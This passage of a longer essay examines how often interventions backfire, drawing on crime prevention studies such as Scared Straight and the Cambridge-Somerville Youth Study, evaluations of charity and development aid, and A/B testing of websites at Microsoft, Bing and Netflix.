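Fifteen of the 22 studies that found harm were unpublished, mostly government reports and dissertations, so someone who read only journals and books would have found seven. The studies also vary in quality. Welsh and Rocque list 19 of the 22 as quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare participants with similar people instead of assigning places by chance. If a court sends its riskiest offenders to a programme, the programme can look harmful when it isn't. One of the drug court studies had only 32 participants.

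Welsh and Rocque don't treat one harmful effect as proof that a programme does harm. They note that ten of the studies that found harm also had positive or null results on other outcomes, and that theirs was not a full systematic review. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews, has low confidence in Welsh and Rocque's findings and high confidence in the Campbell review of Scared Straight.

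### Three explanations for harm

Welsh and Rocque offer three main explanations. The first is faulty theory, meaning that the idea behind the programme was wrong. They put Scared Straight in this category and, more tentatively, boot camps, whose designers had no coherent account of why drill should stop people from offending.

The second explanation is that a sound idea was badly delivered. Welsh and Rocque apply this to drug courts and drug treatment in prison, because both reduce reoffending on average. This is weak evidence, because the original studies contain little information about delivery, and a good average is also compatible with five unlucky or badly matched comparisons out of 154.

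The third explanation is peer influence, which criminologists call deviancy training. When a programme brings delinquent youths together, they may learn from each other that breaking rules earns respect. The criminologist Joan McCord thought this most likely when a programme mixes persistent offenders with boys who have done little wrong. There is some direct evidence for the mechanism. Rorie and colleagues (2011), whom Welsh and Rocque cite, observed nearly 400 activities in an after-school programme and found that children often rewarded their peers' misbehaviour, especially in loosely organised activities.

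Weiss and colleagues (2005) doubt that grouping delinquents together matters much, because an hour a week in a group adds little to the time these youths already spend with delinquent peers. Welsh and Rocque tried to check with their own data. All four harmful juvenile programmes that they could classify worked in groups, as did ten of the 15 adult ones. These numbers can't settle the question without a count of the harmless programmes that also worked in groups, and many of the most effective juvenile programmes do. The five harmful adult programmes that worked one to one need another explanation, possibly labelling, in which people whom officials mark as deviant come to behave that way.

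### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving delinquent and at-risk children an aggressive account of prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, but it had no comparison group. More than 30 American jurisdictions copied the programme, which was cheap (a version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per child) and matched a common belief that fear deters crime.

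*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine trials of prison visits for young people, with 946 participants in total. All nine assigned participants at random or by alternation and compared the visits with no treatment. Seven reported how many in each group reoffended.

| Trial | Odds of reoffending, visit compared with no visit | 95% interval |
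|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 3.75 | 1.11 to 12.67 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 1.51 | 0.61 to 3.77 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 1.05 | 0.54 to 2.07 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 1.09 | 0.44 to 2.66 |
| Texas, 1981 | 1.48 | 0.57 to 3.83 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 5.45 | 1.65 to 18.02 |
| California, 1983 | 2.09 | 0.86 to 5.09 |

Two of the seven prison-visit trials found significant harm, so the significance count is 28.6%, compared with 3.4% for all crime prevention programmes. Every odds ratio is above 1, so the direction count is 100%.

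A count of significant results would class five of the seven trials as null, but the seven together show clear harm. Petrosino and colleagues' pooled odds ratio is about 1.7, with an interval from 1.13 to 2.62 if the true effect varies between programmes. If 40 in 100 youths would reoffend without a visit, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that about 53 would reoffend after one. The simplest explanation is that most or all of these programmes backfired and most of the trials were too small to show it.

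Several of the agencies that referred children to the New Jersey trial broke the random assignment, and the 1979 Michigan trial dropped an unknown number of youths who failed to turn up. In the Cochrane edition of the review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) report that the harm remains significant when either trial or both are excluded. The Virginia trial is the only one in which longer follow-up favoured the programme. Participants did slightly worse than controls at six months and better at nine and twelve, but the evaluators had lost 42% of the sample by nine months and 55% by twelve.

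### Whether anyone could have known to use the narrower class

Picking the worst row of a table after seeing all the rows tends to exaggerate the risk. If every study had a 3.8% chance of finding harm, a group of seven would contain two or more studies that found harm about 3% of the time, and there were 15 groups where this could happen. The agreement among the seven prison-visit trials is better evidence of harm. If the visits made no difference, all seven trials would have results in the harmful direction only about once in 128 tries.

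Officials in 1979 did not have this evidence. Michigan's corrections department had run the state's first trial twelve years before the documentary aired. It randomly assigned 60 delinquent boys to tours of a reformatory or to no treatment, and 43% of those who went on the tours reoffended, against 17% of the others. But the trial appeared only in a short internal document, which hardly discussed this result. Even an official who found it would have had only one trial in the reference class.

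The class also had no obvious boundary at the time. A prison visit could count as a deterrent, a talk by adults with relevant experience, or a cheap one-day event for delinquents, and nobody had counted backfires in any of these classes. Narrowing the class by the harshness of the presentation would have misled people, though it seemed plausible. Petrosino and colleagues suspected that the harshest presentations did the most harm, then noticed that the 1967 Michigan programme, which had one of the worst results, was a tour with no presentation on record.

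By 1983, all seven trials were complete, and Finckenauer's evaluation of the New Jersey programme was available as a book. Officials could have used the narrow reference class from then on, but many didn't. When California's trial came out badly, the state ended the evaluation and kept the programme. In 2003, after Petrosino and colleagues had published the first edition of their review, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of offending.

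Defenders of the visits now argue that their programmes belong to a different reference class. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the documentary, points out that none of the trials is more recent than 1992 and says the programmes have changed since. Petrosino and colleagues reply that effects did not improve between 1967 and 1983, and that anyone running a new version should have to show that it is different. New trials could settle this, but American research agencies have little reason to fund them because most experts consider the programmes useless or harmful.

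### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Welsh and Rocque's 22 harmful crime prevention programmes do not include the best-known one, because none of the 15 reviews covered it. That programme is also the clearest example of how the verdict can depend on the length of follow-up.

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, began recruiting boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville in Massachusetts. Some had a reputation for being difficult and others were average, so that joining would not label a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists formed 325 pairs of boys matched on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would receive help. Counsellors then visited the treated boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took them on trips, tutored them, advised their families and sent almost half of them to summer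 camp. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and to end the programme in 1945.

Researchers compared the groups in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1948 and 1956 and found no effect on crime either time. *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959) describes the second comparison, a ten-year follow-up.

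In the mid-1970s, Joan McCord traced the men again, by then in their forties. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978), she reported that the treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in less prestigious jobs and to have died before 35. They were also less satisfied with their jobs, although many remembered the programme as helpful. She later combined serious crime, early death and diagnoses of alcoholism or severe mental illness into a single measure, by which 42% of the treated men had a bad outcome, compared with 32% of the untreated men.

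The harm appeared only after about thirty years, but it did not reverse an earlier benefit, since nobody had measured one at first. Most evaluations of crime prevention stop within a year of the programme's end, so Welsh and Rocque's 3.4% is mainly a short-term rate.

The main criticism of such findings is that researchers who test many outcomes will find some harm by chance, about one harmful result for every 40 outcomes, even if the programme does nothing. Six harmful results would be surprising if the outcomes were independent, but heavy drinkers are also more likely to be arrested, lose good jobs and die young. A few more heavy drinkers in one group could therefore produce several of the differences. McCord's combined measure replaces the separate tests with one, which has a p-value of 0.02, but she built it after her first analysis had shown the direction of the results.

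The matching was also imperfect. The groups did not differ significantly across a wide range of characteristics, but 78 of the treated boys had an absent father, compared with 58 of the others. However, McCord found that boys with more frequent and longer treatment did worse, as one would expect if the treatment caused the harm. This could also be because counsellors spent more time on the boys with the most trouble. McCord came to blame peer influence here too, though most of the treatment was one-to-one counselling.

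Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed up the men 72 years after the programme ended. By then 446 of the 506 had died, 231 in the treated group and 215 in the control group. There were no statistically significant differences between the groups in overall deaths, deaths before 40 or causes of death. The researchers concluded that the harm to survival seen in middle age had not persisted, and they suggest that the earlier finding on deaths may have been a one-off.

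The figures from Welsh and colleagues leave room for doubt. They estimate that treated men died at a rate 18% higher, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher, so a count based only on the direction of effects would still record a harm. Comparing the numbers of deaths is also a weak test when almost nine in ten men have died, because even a programme that shortened lives would leave few survivors in either group. Welsh and colleagues could not trace the men's offending into old age, so the evidence on crime, the outcome Cabot set out to improve, ends in the 1970s.

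## Charities and development aid

Counts of backfire in medicine and crime prevention give a slight harm the same weight as a disaster. Such counts can be very misleading for charities and aid projects, because some projects affect thousands of times as many people as others, and one very bad project could outweigh many good ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that whole classes of charitable work could be harmful for this reason. They were writing about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to improve the world.

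### Heavy tails of benefit

Statisticians describe height as light-tailed because the tallest people are only a few feet taller than average, and income as heavy-tailed because a few people earn vastly more than everyone else. According to *my notes on searching for outliers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elon Musk would have been about 85,000 km tall in 2021 if height were distributed like income. Light tails usually appear when many independent influences add up, and heavy tails when influences multiply.

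The good that a health programme does per dollar is the product of several factors, such as how bad the disease is and how much the treatment helps. If five such factors each differ threefold between the best programme and the worst, the best does 3⁵, or 243, times as much good per dollar. Kokotajlo and Oprea use the name Heavy Tail Hypothesis for the general claim that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial part of all the good that charity does.

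They argue that much of the appeal of effective altruism depends on this hypothesis. If some charities are a hundred times better than others, research into which ones is very valuable, and it can make sense to fund many long shots in the hope that one succeeds on a huge scale. Donors would gain little from comparing charities that differed by only a few per cent. Donors also have a reason to distrust historical averages, since a short record will often miss the rare enormous success.

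### Why harm might have a heavy tail too

Kokotajlo and Oprea then apply the usual arguments for the hypothesis to harm. Effective altruists point to extraordinary individual successes, but there have been extraordinary failures as well. Effective altruists also argue that charity is an inefficient market. Competition does little to move money from weak charities to strong ones, so superb opportunities can stay unfunded and very harmful charities can stay open. The remaining argument rests on systematic comparisons of how much good different programmes do. It seems the hardest to extend to harm, because researchers looking for the best programmes have little reason to include ones they suspect of being harmful.

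Kokotajlo and Oprea add a new argument about crowding out. Anyone working towards a large goal has some chance of bringing it about and some smaller chance of preventing it, perhaps by taking the place of someone more competent. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points, and joining the effort has a 2% chance of bringing it about and a 1% chance of preventing it. The expected gain is 10 points, but the possible gain and the possible loss are both 1,000 points. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by 80,000 Hours, gives a small example in which a first-year medical student treats an injured pedestrian, and a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance decides not to.

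Another argument for heavy-tailed effects is that estimating an effect, such as that of distributing mosquito nets, often means multiplying many independent quantities, and such products tend to follow a heavy-tailed distribution called the log-normal. A product of positive numbers is never negative, though, so the argument applies to harm only if at least one factor can be negative, as is sometimes the case. The old advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs was very harmful because it reached many families and many followed it, which would have made good advice very valuable.

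Kokotajlo and Oprea's last argument, about the burden of proof, is that someone who has done no research on a set of interventions should be unsure about their effects by many orders of magnitude and has no obvious reason to rule out negative effects.

If harm has a heavy tail, evaluators can't judge a class by its best members. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, claimed that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member. This works for 99 charities worth +1 each and one worth +10,000, because the best charity accounts for 99% of the total. But if one of the 99 is worth −10,000 instead, the total falls to +98, and the best charity's value is about a hundred times that. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class can be harmful on balance even if almost all of its members help. They say this could be true of foreign aid, food aid and philanthropy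 by billionaires. Showing that it is true of any of them would require estimating the size of the worst cases.

### One hundred projects

Suppose a class has 100 projects, of which 99 are worth +1 each and one is worth −150. The backfire rate is 1%, and the total effect is 99 − 150 = −51. A donor who picks a project at random has a 99% chance of doing good but an expected effect of −0.51.

If a share b of projects backfire and the rest each do one point of good, the reference class does net harm when the average backfire does more than (1 − b) ÷ b points of harm. Rarer backfires must be larger to outweigh the successes, but they are harder to find.

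| Backfire rate | Average harm that cancels all the successes | Chance that 100 random projects include no backfire | Projects needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99% | 29,956 |

If 1% of the projects in a large class end in disaster, an evaluator who samples 100 of them has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing every disaster. All 100 would then show an effect of +1, with no sign of the risk.

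Finding one disaster doesn't show how bad the others might be. If harms follow a bell curve, the worst of 1,000 cases is usually only a little worse than the worst of 100, at about 3.2 standard deviations from the average compared with 2.5. If they follow a heavy-tailed power law, in which the chance of a harm larger than x is proportional to x^−1.1, the worst of 1,000 is typically about eight times as bad as the worst of 100.

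Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that a heavy tail of harm also creates an opportunity to do a great deal of good by preventing disasters. Stopping the −150 project would do as much good as 150 new successes. If crude screening stopped the harmful project half the time and wrongly stopped a tenth of the good ones, the expected total would still rise from −51 to about +14. This assumes that reviewers can sometimes recognise a disaster in advance, which officials did not manage with Scared Straight.

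### Disagreement about the argument

Few academics have responded in print to Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper, which had one citation in the Scopus database by April 2026. Other writers disagree about how far its conclusion applies to aid.

80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, accepts that a project's possible harm can equal or exceed its possible benefit. It expects the danger to be greatest in new fields where people can't easily tell whether they are succeeding. It considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and established, and people can often measure success. This is a good reason to expect health workers to notice when a treatment fails, but a weaker reason to expect them to notice harm to things they don't measure.

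A more basic difficulty is that people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any intervention. Persuading people to eat less meat spares farm animals, for example, but farmers could then grow less grain, leaving less for people to eat during a nuclear winter. Kokotajlo and Oprea's burden-of-proof argument doesn't include a way to decide how much weight such a scenario deserves. Accepting every scenario would make every intervention look unsafe, but ignoring them all would mean assuming there is no risk of a rare catastrophe.

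The philosopher Leif Wenar has made a stronger claim. According to John Q's *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024), the central premise of Wenar's critique of effective altruism is that development aid is generally counterproductive, whether it comes from governments or charities. A moderate number of evaluations can test this claim because it is about how aid usually turns out, whereas Kokotajlo and Oprea's claim could be true even if 99 out of 100 evaluations showed a benefit.

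### What evaluations of aid have found

The economist Eva Vivalt founded the non-profit AidGrade in 2012 to collect results from academic studies of aid, as she describes in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*. According to *Generalisability*, an online chapter on trial design, the collection has 635 papers with 15,024 estimates, covering 20 types of programme. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used it to examine how well results from one place predict results in another, and found that effects varied a great deal.

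In an earlier draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt reported that after a study found a significant benefit, the next result was also significantly positive about 32% of the time, insignificant 61% of the time and significantly negative 7% of the time. Among the later results that were significant, about 18% were therefore negative.

The 7% includes only statistically significant harms, so it probably misses many smaller ones. The bell-curve method used above for crime prevention gives a rough correction. A curve with 32% of results above +1.96 standard errors and 7% below −1.96 has a mean of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 2.0, which puts about 31% of results below zero. After removing sampling error, about 28% of the true effects are negative, compared with 19% for crime prevention. On this model, a significant success in one setting correctly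 predicts the sign of the true effect in the next about 72% of the time. The 28% is a share of outcomes, and a programme that worsens one outcome may improve several others. It also covers only programmes that had already succeeded once, and the rate of harm for all aid programmes could be higher.

Vivalt explains on her website why a well-measured effect can still be a poor guide to the effect in other places. Researchers use μ for the average true effect of a type of programme and τ for the standard deviation of the true effect across settings. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the ratio of μ to τ determines how often the programme does harm in a new setting.

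| Average effect ÷ spread between settings (μ/τ) | Settings where the programme does harm | Chance that the effects in two settings have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| 1 | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 2% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the true effect in each setting is known exactly. At a ratio of 0.5, the sign of the effect in one setting predicts the sign in another only slightly better than a coin toss. Larger studies can't improve this, because measuring an effect more precisely doesn't make the settings more alike.

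Governments considering a programme often want evidence from their own country, which means choosing a narrower reference class. In *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt says that geography has little or no effect on the results in AidGrade's data, and that people pay too much attention to the setting. Who runs the programme has a clearer effect. In her 2020 paper, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. If a government copied a charity's programme and the average effect halved while the spread stayed the same, an effect-to-spread ratio of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the share of settings where the programme did harm would rise from 16% to 31%.

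Predicting the size of an effect is harder still. An article published by the Inter-American Development Bank reports that predictions from earlier studies seldom came within 50% of the effect observed in a later study, whichever method the forecaster used. It adds that most programmes with the same goal are statistically indistinguishable, so the one that appears best may do so by chance.

Some other collections report more negative results. Cazachevici and colleagues (2020) gathered 538 estimates, from 95 articles, of how money sent home by migrants affects economic growth. About 40% were significantly positive, 20% significantly negative and 40% insignificant. Many of these are different estimates of the same effect, so some of the spread comes from differences between researchers' methods, and the 20% can't be read as the share of transfers that did harm.

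These data can't rule out rare disasters. AidGrade covers 635 papers on 20 types of programme, or about 32 per type, and there is a 72% chance that 32 projects would include no 1-in-100 disaster. The 15,024 estimates don't help, because about 24 come from each paper. Fitting a bell curve doesn't help either, because it assigns almost no probability to extreme results. If evaluators saw effects averaging +1 with a standard deviation of 2, a project worth −150 would be about 75 standard deviations below the average.

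The outcomes a study measures also limit how much harm it can record. A trial that measures school enrolment in 50 villages can at worst find that enrolment there fell to zero. It would miss a much larger harm, which would have to affect people elsewhere or other parts of the villagers' lives.

### Projects and people outside the evaluations

AidGrade collects academic studies, so it has no results for projects that academics haven't studied. Suppose researchers evaluated 100 of a country's 1,000 aid projects and found that five did harm. The backfire rate among evaluated projects is 5%. Without an assumption about the other 900, the rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 0.5%, if none of the others did harm, to 90.5%, if all of them did.

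Evaluators, like the researchers who test established medical practices, might mostly choose projects they doubt. But unevaluated projects could also be worse, because an organisation that suspects its project is failing has little incentive to pay for a study, and one that can organise a trial is probably better run than one that can't. Vivalt's finding about governments suggests that trials run by academics and charities can overstate how well the same programme works when a government runs it. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2014), she reported surprisingly little sign of biased reporting in the studies she collected, especially the randomised trials. This is reassuring about the results of the projects studied, but it doesn't show how researchers chose them.

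Even a slight tendency among evaluators to avoid the worst projects can hide a heavy tail of harm, and a strong one can hide it almost completely. If evaluators were ten times less likely to study the −150 project than each of the 99 good ones, disasters would make up about 0.1% of evaluated projects instead of 1%. A set of 100 evaluations would then have about a 90% chance of including no disasters.

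Evaluations also leave out people who were never in the study. John Q discusses Wenar's example of mosquito nets that people use for fishing, which could lead to overfishing. A trial that counts malaria cases would miss any harm to people downstream who depend on the fish. Determining whether the nets do more good than harm would require estimating the size of both effects.

Harm to outsiders can make a programme look better. Suppose a charity hires nurses away from public clinics in neighbouring villages that serve as the study's comparison group. Health improves by 2 points in the programme villages and worsens by 3 points in an equal number of comparison villages. The evaluator subtracts the change in the comparison villages from the change in the programme villages and reports a benefit of 5 points, although the programme has done net harm.

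Other effects reach a whole country. Kono and Montinola (2009) found that sustained aid helps autocrats stay in power over the long run because they can stockpile it for a crisis, while each individual payment does more to help democratic leaders stay in power. A trial that compares villages within one country can't detect either effect, since all the villages have the same government.

80,000 Hours raises a similar problem, that a project can do good directly and still be counterproductive if its donors and employees would otherwise have supported something better. To allow for this, people working on international development often compare a project with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. This comparison can help identify projects that use money and staff that could do more good elsewhere, but it would still miss serious harm to people nobody had thought to include.

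## Changes to websites and apps

Companies that run large websites can measure failure rates better than evaluators of aid, who see a small and perhaps unrepresentative share of projects. These companies test thousands of changes and count the failures. Their usual method is the A/B test, which Kohavi explains in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013). The company randomly splits its users into two groups and makes a single change to the product for one group. Analysts then compare the groups on a measure such as revenue per user and check whether the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

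In 2013 Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had more than 250 A/B tests running on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. Microsoft as a whole now runs about 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). That is more than four times the number of medical trials that van Zwet and colleagues took from Cochrane's database. Each test compares a change with the current product, and the denominator of the backfire rate is the number of ideas tested.

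### Ideas that do harm from the start

Dmitriev's *A/B Testing at Scale*, a set of slides from Microsoft, reports that about a third of the company's ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it significantly worse. The backfire rate, counting only significantly worse results, is therefore about 33%, compared with 3.4% for crime prevention programmes and 5% to 7% for new medical treatments.

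The direction count must be higher still. The bell-curve method used above for crime prevention gives a curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so about half of the true effects would be harmful. Microsoft's tests are also much more precise than medical trials. By the formula used above for those trials, about 7% of the estimates would have the wrong sign, compared with 21% in Cochrane's data.

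Changes to other websites seem less likely to have any effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* covers 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimates that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Chance makes 5% of such effects look significant, which is 3.5% of all effects. The paper reports that these false positives made up 18% to 25% of the significant results. This implies that only about 14% to 19% of all effects were significant in either direction, so the share of significant harms must have been well below the one-third at Microsoft.

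*Squoosh Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 318 past website tests, has results closer to Microsoft's. The new version won 137 tests (43%), the original won 113 (36%) and 68 (21%) were inconclusive. But a benchmark needs cases with a right answer, and the low share of inconclusive tests suggests either a preference for clear results or a loose definition of winning.

Most companies publish only the share of ideas that succeed. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected the figures in the second column below and calculated those in the last column.

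| Company or source | Ideas that succeeded | Ideas that were flat or harmful | Chance that a significant win is a fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 80% | 11.1% |
| Bing | 15% | 85% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 90% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 92% | 26.4% |

The third column counts both harmful and flat results as failures, so it is not a backfire rate. At Bing, 85% of ideas did not succeed, but this could mean that 15% were harmful and 70% flat, or that 60% were harmful and 25% flat. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer also warn that companies may count successes in different ways and that nobody knows the true rates.

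The last column shows how well a test protects users from bad ideas. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements, and its tests have 80% power. It will detect 80 of the improvements. If the other 900 ideas do nothing, about 22 of them will look like significant improvements by chance, so about 22% of the 102 apparent improvements will be false. A harmful idea is less likely than a useless one to pass by chance, so harmful ideas should make up only a small part of what the company launches.

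Proposed ideas and changes that passed a test are therefore different reference classes with very different backfire rates. At Microsoft, about a third of proposed ideas did measurable harm, even though the teams behind them expected them to help. In any field, a proposal that nobody can test has more in common with these proposed ideas than with changes that passed a test.

### Why a well-optimised product has a lower success rate

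Kohavi reports that fewer ideas succeed in an optimised product such as Bing. Suppose a company is using the fifth best of ten possible wordings for a button. Four of the other nine are better, so a random replacement helps 44% of the time. After some successful tests the company is using the second best, and a random replacement helps 11% of the time. The success rate falls because the current wording is harder to beat, even though the ideas are no worse.

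New drugs face the same difficulty when they are compared with an established treatment. But an A/B test of a button doesn't require equipoise, so a company can try an idea that most of its staff expect to fail.

Optimisation may not explain the whole difference between 33% and 8%. The most obvious improvements are also the largest, and the smaller ones that remain are harder to detect. A mature product could therefore have a low success rate partly because its tests miss real gains. The data in the table aren't enough to separate these explanations, and neither implies that more ideas are harmful in a mature product.

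### The size of the harms

Microsoft's backfire rate is high partly because its tests can detect tiny effects. Kohavi and colleagues (2026) report that the effects of website changes are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. In thousands of Microsoft experiments, mostly at Bing, effects were rarely over 0.3%. If only harms above 3% counted, Microsoft's backfire rate would be close to zero.

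They also give a formula for the number of users a test needs in each group to have 80% power:

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. In an online shop where 5% of visitors buy something, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.75% takes about 122,000 users in each group, and detecting a fall to 4.95% takes about 3 million. Each version in a Bing test reaches at least 100,000 users and sometimes tens of millions, so Bing can detect harms that researchers would report as no difference in a study of a few hundred offenders.

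Small websites can learn little from their own tests. An academic study of 919 visits found that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 7 million users, and their combined estimate was a rise of 0.21%, which could be due to chance. If 0.21% is the true effect, the original test had about a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit and almost the same chance of finding a significant harm.

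Faults in the software can also produce a false backfire. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its appeal for donations and got an estimated effect of −15%. Its staff thought this implausible and asked a statistician to investigate. He noticed that the share of data from the new version had drifted between 50% and 100% during the test, when it should have stayed at 50%.

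### From two weeks to two months

These rates mostly describe effects over a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day workshop on longer-term effects with specialists from 15 online platforms. Most participants did not regard effects that change sign between the short run and the long run as a common problem.

Much of the evidence comes from companies' own records. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. When Pinterest added a badge to its app, the increase in daily users was 7% at first and 2.5% in the long run. Google found that short-run effects usually at least point in the same direction as long-run effects.

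The most detailed evidence is from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 tests of the algorithms that choose what to show each subscriber. The tests had 1,098 arms, each comparing a new version with the existing one. For every arm, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result. If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant positive prediction, its decisions would have matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time, and it would have launched no arm that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

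Zhang and colleagues also describe the 95% as agreement between statistical conclusions, but this doesn't fit their other figures. The predictions were not significant for 86.5% of arms, compared with 79% for the 63-day results, so the two can have agreed on at most 92.5% of arms. The 95% makes sense only as agreement between launch decisions.

On that reading, the paper's figures also give a rate of harm. The prediction identified 65% of the arms that won at 63 days, and 79% of the arms it would have launched were winners. Missed winners and false winners together therefore equal about 0.52 times the number of winners. If these errors make up 5% of all arms, winners make up about 10%, the same success rate as in the table above. Since 21% of arms had a significant result at 63 days, about 11% must have been significantly harmful.

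The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a manager who refused to launch anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The absence of harmful launches is more informative. The prediction would have launched about 87 arms, so if the arms were independent, the true share of harmful launches could still be as high as 3%. (Arms in the same test share a comparison group, so there is somewhat less information than this suggests.)

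The backfire rate is therefore very different from the later-reversal rate. At Netflix, about one arm in nine was harmful, but none of the 87 or so apparent winners was significantly harmful seven weeks later. The fact that a third of Microsoft's ideas do harm doesn't mean that a third of its successful launches will go bad. Most new ideas aren't necessarily safe, either, just because reversals are rare.

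The Netflix comparison is biased towards agreement because the 63-day outcome is an average that includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises a daily metric by 4 points for 14 days, then lowers it by 1 point for the other 49. The 63-day average effect is still +0.11, although the change has been harmful for seven weeks. Random differences between the groups in the first two weeks also affect both the 14-day and 63-day results.

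Even so, Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable argument for short tests. The prediction misses about a third of the winners, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make the same gains. But two-week tests could free up enough capacity to run as many as 300% more. This assumes that slow harms don't matter, which is reasonable if none appear after day 63, but their data can't show whether any do.

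### Changes that reverse later

Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are more common for some kinds of change. Games that charge players aggressively can earn more at first and less later, as players leave. Price tests at Airbnb can also mislead, because the best price for a night depends on how far away the date is, and a short test can't cover every night from first listing to stay. The largest group of examples involves the quality of what users see.

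*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest case, an experiment at Facebook. Facebook lowers the ranking of posts that its software classes as low quality. It switched off many of these adjustments for a random group of users. The adjustments that mattered most had lowered the ranking of clickbait and links to "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month the users in this group were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

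In two similar cases, the change looked harmful at first. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. Within three months, viewing time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. After Facebook cut its notifications to the most relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

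As with sentences outside prison, the label depends on which version is the intervention. If the intervention is adding Facebook's quality filters, then in the same data it looked harmful at first and later turned out to be good. In all three cases, a team that judged by the first few weeks would have favoured the lower-quality product. These errors all push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across many tests.

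Long experiments also have problems. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company usually keeps altering its product, so a comparison over two years may measure a series of changes instead of one. Dmitriev notes that users who remain until the end of a long test differ a lot from the average user. The Facebook experiment may also have understated the harm. Publishers had little reason to make more clickbait when only a sample of users lost the filters, but they might have done so if Facebook had removed the filters for everyone.

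A reversal like Facebook's can occur when a change helps quickly and does harm slowly. Participants at the workshop reported that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half of its final size. If the gap between the effect and its final size shrinks by the same proportion each day, only about 28% of the effect has appeared after two weeks. The table below shows an invented change that immediately raises activity by 0.4% but gradually drives people away, a loss that eventually reaches 1%.

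| Time for half of the cost to appear | Effect on day 14 | Effect on day 63 | Effect after two years | Day on which the change becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | +0.12% | −0.37% | −0.60% | 22 |
| One year | +0.37% | +0.29% | −0.35% | 269 |

A test as long as Netflix's will detect harm that appears within months. If the harm takes a year or more to appear, a two-week test and a nine-week test will both miss it, their results will agree, and the change will be approved either way. Agreement between results at 14 and 63 days is therefore evidence only about quick effects. Some harms, such as those from certain introduced species, take decades to appear, far longer than any A/B test runs.

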